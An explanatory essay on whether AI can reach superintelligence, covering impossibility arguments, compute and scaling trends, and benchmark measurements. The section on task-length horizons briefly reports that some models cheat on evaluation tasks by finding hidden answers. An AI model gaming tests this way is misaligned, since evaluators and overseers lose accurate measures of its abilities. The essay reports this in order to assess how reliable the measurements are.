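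Their formal argument relies on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long run equals the average over many separate runs at a single moment. Rolling a die is ergodic because one person who rolls ten thousand times will get nearly the same average, about 3.5, as ten thousand people who each roll once.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so wealth averaged over a very large number of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of their starting wealth, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100 and plays a hundred rounds, the expected wealth is about $13,000, while the typical player has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven finishes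 ahead, and the average is so high because a tiny number win enormous sums.

Training adjusts a machine learning model until it makes few errors, on average, over a set of past examples. This gives good reason to expect few errors in future only if future examples come from the same distribution, with the same kinds of case turning up equally often. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no set of examples can be adequate, because people and societies keep changing and each conversation creates a context that has never existed before.

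This makes machine learning harder, but far from impossible. If the distribution changes, a low error rate in training no longer guarantees a low error rate later, but many methods work without such a guarantee. In the gamble, for example, the spread of wealth among the players changes every round, while the rule that produces it stays the same. A learner that recorded the ratio of each player's wealth to the previous round's would see 1.5 half the time and 0.6 half the time throughout the game. It could then forecast both the average fortune and the typical one.

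Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is simple, but say that real complex systems lack its regularity. That claim doesn't follow from non-ergodicity, and it must have exceptions. Grammar, arithmetic and the price of bread change slowly enough for people to learn them, and Landgrebe and Smith themselves accept that language models have captured mostly correct syntax. Their argument therefore depends on how much of intelligent behaviour relies on regularities that last long enough to be useful, which can't be worked out from a definition of ergodicity.

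They also give three replies to the argument that a computer could simulate a brain. First, Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system is a conjecture, and they think modern physics doesn't support it, because the models physics uses mostly fit artificial or highly idealised settings. Second, even if the principle were true, simulating a brain would require the equations and the starting state, including the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings. Third, an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one course of events and would not be a model that predicts an open environment.

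Deutsch's principle is unproven. The point about measurement also seems right, but it concerns whether anyone could copy a brain, whereas the argument for possibility needs only that some program would do what a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and they concede most of the possibility claim when they say they don't regard the dynamics of a complex system as uncomputable once somebody knows them. Their last objection sets too high a standard, because living mathematicians also follow only one course of events and can't predict their environment, yet they prove theorems.

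Rapaport (2023), a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, thinks engineers do not need a full model of a brain. The book's argument includes the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* distinguishes emulation, which reproduces the inner steps of a process, from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. For example, two programs can sort a list by different steps and produce the same ordered list. Human abilities also vary, so a machine would only have to perform somewhere within the human range, and it could do so without resembling any particular brain.

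Rapaport also objects to the required standard. The book requires self-driving cars to have a reliability that only mathematical proof can provide, a standard human drivers have never met. It also argues only that complex systems don't meet the conditions for any *known* type of mathematical model, which doesn't show that suitable models are impossible. One complex systems textbook it cites calls such systems algorithmic and rejects the view that nobody will ever understand them.

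Smith's own description of the obstacle has the same weakness. In the University at Buffalo's announcement of the book, *Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, the two compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine, but Smith also says that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. New mathematics could not make a perpetual motion machine work, because the laws of thermodynamics forbid it. If new mathematics could remove the barriers to human-level AI, they are a much weaker reason to say that it will never be built.

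People are again the hardest case for the argument. If nothing that learns from the past can cope with a changing world, then we can't either, since we have only past experience to learn from. Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and in fact define intelligence this way. On their own account, then, a physical object can cope with a world that doesn't repeat itself. They would say that the brain does so without mathematical models. But evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it, and they still have to show that engineers can't produce something equivalent through trial, error and training.

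To their credit, Landgrebe and Smith predict that properly designed tests will show that machines cannot cope with sequences absent from their training material. They also argue that existing benchmarks are too flawed to prove the opposite, but admit that a bad benchmark is no evidence of impossibility. As a general claim, the prediction has already failed, because AI systems have proved long-standing conjectures whose proofs nobody had written down before. Mathematics has strict rules and so is not a complex system in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, which means they could fall back on a narrower prediction about dialogue, practical skill and other work among people, where success is harder to define.

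### Gödel's theorem

The oldest of these arguments comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules exact enough for a machine to apply. A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed that for any consistent system capable of basic arithmetic, there is a true statement about numbers that the system cannot prove.

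The statement, usually called G, amounts to "this system does not prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so. That contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore doesn't prove G, which is what G states, so G is true.

The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out a mechanical mind, and Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Suppose a machine could prove everything a human mathematician can. Because the machine works by fixed rules, it has its own statement G, which it can't prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that the mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, and so knows something the machine can't prove and can't be equivalent to it. They said the same of every machine that anyone might propose.

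The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave as early as 1960, is that the mathematician has not seen that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the machine is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician would have to know that the machine is consistent. Consistency may seem obvious for a small set of familiar axioms, but a program equivalent to a human mind would be so complicated that nobody could tell by inspecting it whether it ever contradicts itself.

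Even if mathematicians were equivalent to the machine, they could not skip the inspection and infer its consistency from their own, because humans are not known to be consistent. There is a good deal of evidence that they aren't. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few axioms that seemed self-evident, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody noticed the mistake in it for eleven years.

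Lucas and Penrose acknowledged that people make mistakes, but replied that these are slips, which people correct, and that their argument concerns what mathematicians would accept on careful reflection. This is a reasonable idealisation, but Frege reflected carefully and still adopted inconsistent axioms. If idealised mathematicians may correct their errors, so may a machine. Gödel's theorem limits systems that never contradict themselves, and a program that guesses, checks and sometimes revises its conclusions is not obviously such a system, even though a computer runs it by fixed rules.

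The philosopher C. H. Whiteley illustrated the problem in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, but everyone else can see that it is true and say so. Lucas's inability to do the same is not evidence of how intelligent he is compared with other people, and the same reasoning applies to a machine that cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.

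Even if the argument were sound, it would show only that human mathematicians can recognise the truth of certain statements constructed so that a given computer can't prove them. A machine could fail to prove any of these statements and still outperform people at physics, law, engineering and most of mathematics.

### What an impossibility proof would need

"Human-level intelligence" is too vague a term to appear in a theorem, but to prove that machines cannot reach it, it would be enough to precisely define one intellectual task that people can do and prove that no feasible machine can. None of the tasks in the arguments above qualifies, because nobody has shown that people can learn arbitrary patterns, predict complex systems accurately or certify their own consistency.

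The assumptions would also have to match the situation engineers are in. Engineers can build in helpful starting assumptions, use approximations and accept some errors, and they work with data from one particular world. Many theorems about AI leave these things out. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) collected more than forty impossibility results and found some too specific and others dependent on hidden assumptions. Many of the results show that some kind of perfection is impossible, such as complete certainty that a program is safe. These limits may matter a great deal to anyone who wants to control a superintelligence, but they don't prevent one from existing. Brcic and Yampolskiy themselves assume that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour.

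Finally, the conclusion has to agree with what brains and computers already do. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert met all these conditions in 1969, when they proved that single-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, cannot compute certain functions. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to networks with one layer. Guerzhoy notes that one can also read their arguments as a broader claim that networks with several layers could not handle more complex functions at any practical size. Later networks with many layers did handle such functions.

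In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller observed that the language model GPT-2 could not reliably complete "Three plus five equals" and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained on text alone. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do such sums within the year.

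## Growth in computing power and what could stop it

Since no known proof rules out human-level machines, the conditional claim depends on how much computing people can afford and what they can do with it. Better chips explain only part of the recent growth. Companies have also spent far more on chips, and researchers have found ways to get the same results with fewer operations.

### Three sources of growth

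Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. For AI, the amount of computing a dollar buys matters more. Genewein and colleagues estimate that this has grown about 50% a year for six decades. The research group Epoch AI gets nearly the same figure for AI chips, 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. After adjusting for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 chip costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing.

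Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency has improved about threefold a year, so reaching a fixed level of performance takes a third as much computing each year as the year before. Their example is the network that learned to label ImageNet photographs in 2012. Later programs matched its performance with less and less computing. Effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows by the product of the three rates, or 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year.

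Ten years of growth look very different depending on which of these trends continue.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth in ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three trends continue | 11.25-fold | 32 billion-fold |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5-fold | 3.4 million-fold |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5-fold | 58-fold |

One year at the top rate brings about as much growth as six years of better chips alone. The claim that superintelligence will follow "if computing keeps advancing" could refer to any of these rows, and the first is more than 500 million times the last. So it is largely a claim about investment and research.

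The middle row assumes that companies keep spending at today's level, but even that would have large effects. Genewein and colleagues use a slightly lower growth rate, fourfold a year, and calculate that computing that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. This would make existing AI abilities cheap but wouldn't necessarily produce new ones.

It is hard to believe that the growth in the top row could last a full decade. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. If that spending grew 2.5-fold annually, it would exceed the current output of the world economy, roughly $120 trillion, in the ninth year.

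Growth across the industry is already somewhat slower than Genewein and colleagues assume. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during a surge in 2023. That growth reflects both better chips and higher spending, which together would give 3.75-fold growth a year at Genewein and colleagues' rates. If algorithmic gains add a further threefold a year, the combined growth is 7.5-fold a year, or about 560 million-fold in a decade.

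The largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the supply grows 2.5-fold, that run's share of the supply doubles every year. Starting from 1% of the supply, the largest run would need all of it within seven years, so the two growth rates have to converge before then.

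Algorithmic efficiency is the most uncertain of the three rates. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate of sixfold a year for modern models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress in a small experiment. They trained models using different combinations of the published model designs and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

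The experiment probably misses some of the progress, because many innovations help more at larger scale. Its largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, while the largest known run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ by Epoch AI's estimate. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers, in which one technique saves about 10% at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

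If Davidson is right about this, the three rates aren't independent. Researchers need ever larger runs to discover such techniques and to benefit from them, so algorithmic progress would probably slow if spending stopped growing. The 3.4 million in the middle row would then be too high, unless AI's own contribution to research offsets the slowdown.

### What more computing buys

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. For computing power, a common form is

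L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and C is the computing used in training. E is the part of the loss that more computing cannot remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest, A × C^(−α), is the reducible error. A and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

If α is 0.05, ten times the computing cuts the reducible error by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Another tenfold increase removes 11% of what is left, and halving the reducible error takes about a million times the computing. If developers put all the growth in effective compute into training a single model, ten years of growth would cut the reducible error by about 70% at the table's top rate, 53% at the middle rate, and 18% at the bottom rate.

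Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and colleagues found this pattern in language models in 2020, and the podcast CoRecursive reproduces their plots. Developers have used the pattern to predict a large model's loss from smaller models before training it. But the pattern is a curve fitted to past training runs, and Genewein and colleagues note that simple scaling laws have broken down in some cases.

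Genewein and colleagues describe two extremes for how much ability each reduction in loss brings. At one extreme, each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, so exponential growth in computing produces only steady progress. At the other, ability grows in proportion to effective compute, so it grows exponentially too. They think the truth could lie anywhere between the two, so the conditional claim allows very different timescales even if every hardware trend continues.

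### The fall in loss during 2026

Under a scaling law, if effective compute grows at a steady rate, loss falls by a little less each year because each drop is a fixed percentage of a shrinking amount. The loss of OpenAI's models has recently fallen by more each year instead. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by the company's chief scientist, gives the models' pretraining loss, measured after they have learned to predict text but before any further training.

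Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to "chocolate". The model's loss is the average over all the tokens in the test text.

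OpenAI tested its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing major results in mathematics. A model would get a loss of 0.99 if it gave every correct token a probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 if that probability were 47%.

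METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to data for 13 of these models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

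Under the scaling law above, with α at 0.05 and a floor of zero, lowering the loss from 0.9 to 0.744 in one year would take about 45 times as much effective compute, and a higher floor would raise that figure. The trend would supply about 11 times as much. The exponent for OpenAI's code may well be different, but ordinary growth in computing doesn't look like enough.

One explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once in a model it finished around March 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Techkoll reports that the loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change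 is less clear, partly because the company's earlier models had kept improving.

Catching up seems to explain a good part of the jump. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the future than the slope since February. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by 0.23 in about four years, or nearly 0.06 a year. That is still more than twice the rate METR found for 2022 to 2025.

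Measurement problems could also exaggerate the break. The sample of code was small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so without a correction the newer models would look worse than they are, and the trend before 2026 would look flatter. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact of this general kind, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

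On any of these accounts, the figures count against the view that pretraining had already stopped yielding improvements by 2025. They are much weaker evidence that superintelligence is coming. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, but developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss does not capture this second stage at all.

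Pretraining loss can miss large differences in ability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but Lorica (2026) gives their scores on an index of ability as 127 and 149 in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Conversely, when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster in 2026, two such indexes showed no matching change in trend. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer written answer to work through a problem, which the loss doesn't measure.

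No one knows what loss a superintelligence would have. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70. That may be right, but no formula connects a loss of 0.70 with outperforming ten thousand experts, and so far nobody has predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### Electricity, chips, money and data

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examined four things that could stop the growth of training runs: power, chip production, a shortage of data, and delays within the computation. These delays arise because parts of a training run have to happen one after another, so beyond some point extra chips cannot make it finish sooner. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be technically feasible by 2030, with power and chips as the main obstacles. That is 400 times the estimated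 computation used to train Grok 4, an increase that would take less than four years if training runs grew fivefold each year.

Electricity is probably the most visible limit. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that, under governments' stated policies, the world's data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, with slow grid connections holding back growth. If sales of new computing kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would rise about 39-fold in four years. Twice the electricity could run that much hardware only if chips did far more work per unit of energy and AI took a larger share of data centres' electricity. If the agency is right, growth in computing will probably slow somewhat before 2030.

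The power demand of individual training runs is growing faster than electricity use as a whole. According to a summary reposted on Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, expect the largest runs in 2030 to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. The largest data centres today draw about one gigawatt. A run drawing 16 gigawatts for a year would use 140 terawatt-hours, 14% of the agency's figure for all the world's data centres combined. Developers can work around slow grid expansion by building their own power stations or splitting a run between sites in different regions.

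Computing power cannot keep growing indefinitely. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026), a speculative essay, argues that the Earth's capacity to shed waste heat will eventually limit computing more than data or capital will. The power drawn by the largest training runs has been more than doubling every year. If it doubled yearly from one gigawatt, it would match humanity's current total power use, about 20,000 gigawatts, in a little over 14 years. Solar power adds little heat because the sunlight would have reached the Earth anyway, and moving computers into orbit would require enormous radiators. But this limit is still more than ten doublings away, and other limits would probably slow the growth long before then.

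Chips and memory are scarce now. Epoch AI says demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and the International Energy Agency lists chip packaging and memory among the shortages that limit data centres. Memory matters because a processor sits idle until its data arrives. Manufacturers can increase supply quickly when they have the capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google, 65% more than in the second quarter. Because the newer chips were more powerful, the total computing power shipped doubled. New factories take years to build, so designers also reduce the computing that models need, for example by having them use only some of their parts for each token.

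Bigger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives the example of xAI's Colossus, a cluster of over 100,000 chips drawing around 300 megawatts, built in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, would take four to five years. A company that must commit that far ahead has to guess future demand, and will find it harder to multiply its computing fivefold every year. So far the supply of new computing has kept growing 2.5-fold a year, but many of today's data centres were small enough to build in a year or two.

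Money may run out before any of these physical inputs. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and now spends at an annual rate close to a hundred times that. Investors will finance further increases only while they expect AI to earn the money back. Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* judged that growth could continue to 2030. It named a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons that the pace might change, along with the automation of research, which could speed growth up.

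*Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly starting sometime between 2027 and 2029. Repeating the scaling of the roughly six years after ChatGPT's launch would then take another 20 to 25 years. If superintelligence depends on scale, this slowdown would delay it, perhaps by decades. The slowdown would not rule out superintelligence, since chips would keep getting cheaper and a company with rising revenue could pay for larger training runs without new investors.

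Training data may run short sooner. Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate that there are about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. A common rule of thumb is to train a model on 20 tokens for each of its parameters, the numbers set during training, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. By those figures, a run of 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations would use the entire stock. The run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI considered feasible would need about 800 trillion tokens, more than twice the estimated stock.

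The rule describes how to reach a given loss with the least computing power, so developers could still train the larger model by reusing text, though less efficiently. They can also choose text more carefully, which produced most of the gains Patel and Han measured. Or they can have models generate training data by attempting problems in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the answers. Developers already do this in reinforcement learning, and o3's gain over GPT-4o suggests that it works well for such tasks. It's less clear how to produce good data for tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly, such as running a company.

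### What would count against the conditional claim

Whether a slump counts against the conditional claim depends on which row of the table the claim is about. If the claim assumes only that chips keep improving, it implies that a 58-fold gain per decade will eventually be enough for superintelligence, even if investment collapses. If it also assumes that spending and research keep growing, it doesn't apply to a future in which investors pull back.

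Whether a stall counts against the conditional claim also depends on its cause. If governments capped the size of data centres, investment would fall, but this would not be evidence for or against the claim, which already assumes that nobody deliberately stops AI. A stall of ten years or more because larger systems no longer earned back their cost would be evidence against it. It would suggest that the "affordable" link in the chain fails, because each further step towards superintelligence costs more than it is worth to the people paying. A lasting slowdown in chip improvement would also weaken the claim. If performance per dollar grew 5% a year instead of 49%, it would rise only 1.6-fold in a decade.

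If additional computing stopped improving models, that would be stronger evidence, because it could happen while money and chips were plentiful. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a forum comment, argues that only a change in how loss depends on computing could refute a scaling law, not a shortage of chips or text. With an exponent of 0.05, a hundredfold increase in effective compute should cut the reducible error by about 21%. If several developers made that increase with adequate data and saw almost no improvement, the scaling law would have failed.

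The conditional claim could also fail even if loss keeps falling as predicted. The systems might gain little ability at work that experts find hard, and a second stage of training might stop improving them. Only direct tests of what the systems can do would reveal this.

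## Measured abilities of AI systems and whether they level off near human performance

Nobody has written a test that only a superintelligence could pass. Test designers need to be able to mark the answers, so they mostly set problems that people have already solved. A perfect score then shows that a system has matched the people who wrote the answers, but not how far it might surpass them. Test results can still show whether progress slows as systems approach the level of skilled people. It should slow if human ability, or the human writing that models learn from, limits what AI systems can do.

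### One scale for many tests

Any single test stops being useful once the best systems all score close to 100%. Epoch AI gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges 41 tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. The method comes from education, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

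Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together, so a model gets a high C by doing well on benchmarks where other good models do badly. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to fix the scale.

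In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The new record is 24 points above the score of GPT-5, which came out fifteen months earlier, so the recent rate is closer to 19 points a year.

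Fourteen points raise a model's score more on some benchmarks than on others. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, the slope is 0.21, and fourteen points would take a model from 50% to 95%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, the slope is 0.08, and they would take it only from 50% to 75%.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out that the steady rise isn't built into the method, which uses no information about dates or computing power. But Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores can show that one model is better than another but not by how much, because a small step in score might reflect a huge advance in real ability or hardly any. If so, nobody can infer from the index that intelligence is growing faster than it was. The index could still reveal a ceiling, because if ability stopped growing, new models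 would stop beating old ones on hard tests.

Epoch AI's index compares models only with each other. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, adds nine tiers of people, from the average person to committees of experts. It also splits the single scale into several, because most people find abstract puzzles easy and expert science questions nearly impossible, while many models are the opposite. By August 2026, the best models had passed every human tier on science knowledge. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best model scored 94.6% and experts scored 81.2%. On long computer-based tasks, the models roughly matched skilled generalists. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

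Progress showed no sign of slowing on any of these three scales, including the one where models had already surpassed every human tier. This is weak evidence against a ceiling near human performance. The science questions reward broad but shallow knowledge, which a system trained on most of the internet easily acquires. The data are also sparse, with scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. Four of the ten statistical runs placed the best models below even the average person on abstract puzzles.

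### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve for each system, in which the probability of success, p, falls as the human time, t, rises:

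log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

The system's 50% time horizon is 2^(a/b), the value of t at which p is one half. It measures the difficulty of tasks the system can do, and the system usually finishes them much faster than a person would. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks around that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

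GPT-4 had a time horizon of four minutes, meaning it could finish tasks that take a person that long. From 2019 to 2025 the longest horizon doubled about every seven months, and growth has since sped up. In January, Cotra forecast that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), but by early March METR already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In November METR released an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

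The individual figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of the tasks were hard enough to challenge it. Of the 31 long tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five had human times that METR had measured instead of estimated. Some models also cheat, for example by finding the hidden answers. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted attempts that involved cheating.

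The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the older data with the uncertainty in the human times included. Plausible errors could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

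Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

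Extending the trend to superintelligence, taken here as the ability to do what ten thousand experts could do in ten years, gives only a rough estimate. That is 100,000 years of work, about five million times a working week. Getting there from a one-week horizon would take 22 doublings, or just under seven years at 3.6 months each and about thirteen at the older rate. The actual time could be shorter, because a research field divides much of its work into pieces that people do in parallel, and METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task. It could also be much longer, because the horizon is measured at a 50% success rate and mostly on software tasks. The result couldn't be checked on METR's scale, because that would require timing people on a task that occupies a whole field for a decade.

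Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks, which come with clear instructions and automatic marking. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from the two measures with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their own research work. For tasks that the models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Critics have objected that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would shorten the companies' horizons however good the models were. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a gap after giving six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

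### Leaked answers and gamed scores

Landgrebe and Smith, who think machines cannot cope with a changing world, also reject benchmark scores as evidence of general ability. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults on which the best models scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after it audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the official solutions, which strongly suggests that those solutions were in their training data. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer set designed to prevent this, leading models at first scored about 23%, although its tasks are also harder.

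Companies can inflate a score without any leak. On Chatbot Arena, people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests 20 equally good versions and luck typically shifts a score by 10 points either way. The luckiest version will score about 19 points above its true level. Landgrebe and Smith see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

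Many published scores are probably too high for these reasons. But errors can also make scores too low. Many of the flawed SWE-bench problems had tests that rejected correct solutions. Unsolved mathematical problems and questions about future events make better tests, because answers that nobody knows yet cannot leak.

### Learning from people and surpassing them

Models learn largely from human writing, and a perfect copy of human work would be no better than the original. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", the possibility that models trained on human concepts will not form new ones. For example, a model trained only on physics from before 1900 might apply those concepts very well but never form the concept of the quantum.

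However, predicting text can take more skill than writing it. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and print the product followed by its factors, but a model that has to predict the factors from the product must factorise it. Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which can reward solutions that no person has written down.

Game-playing programs have gone well past human level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, in 2016. AlphaZero then learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without human examples, and became superhuman at all three. Chess programs have kept improving, and the best now have ratings roughly 700 points above the highest that any person has reached. A player rated that far below an opponent should expect to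 win less than 2% of the points, but the comparison is approximate because programs earn their ratings mainly against one another.

Much intellectual work lacks the fixed rules and clear winner of a game. Mathematics is closer to such work than games are, because there are endless possible lines of attack and nobody knows in advance whether any will succeed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that on 20 November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes up to x never differs from a smooth formula by much more than √x. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, but Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude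 far outpaced me near the finish line".

On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. Every square matrix of complex numbers maps at least one line through the origin into itself. For decades mathematicians had asked whether the infinite-dimensional counterparts of matrices must also map some smaller space into itself, and the paper constructs one that doesn't. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

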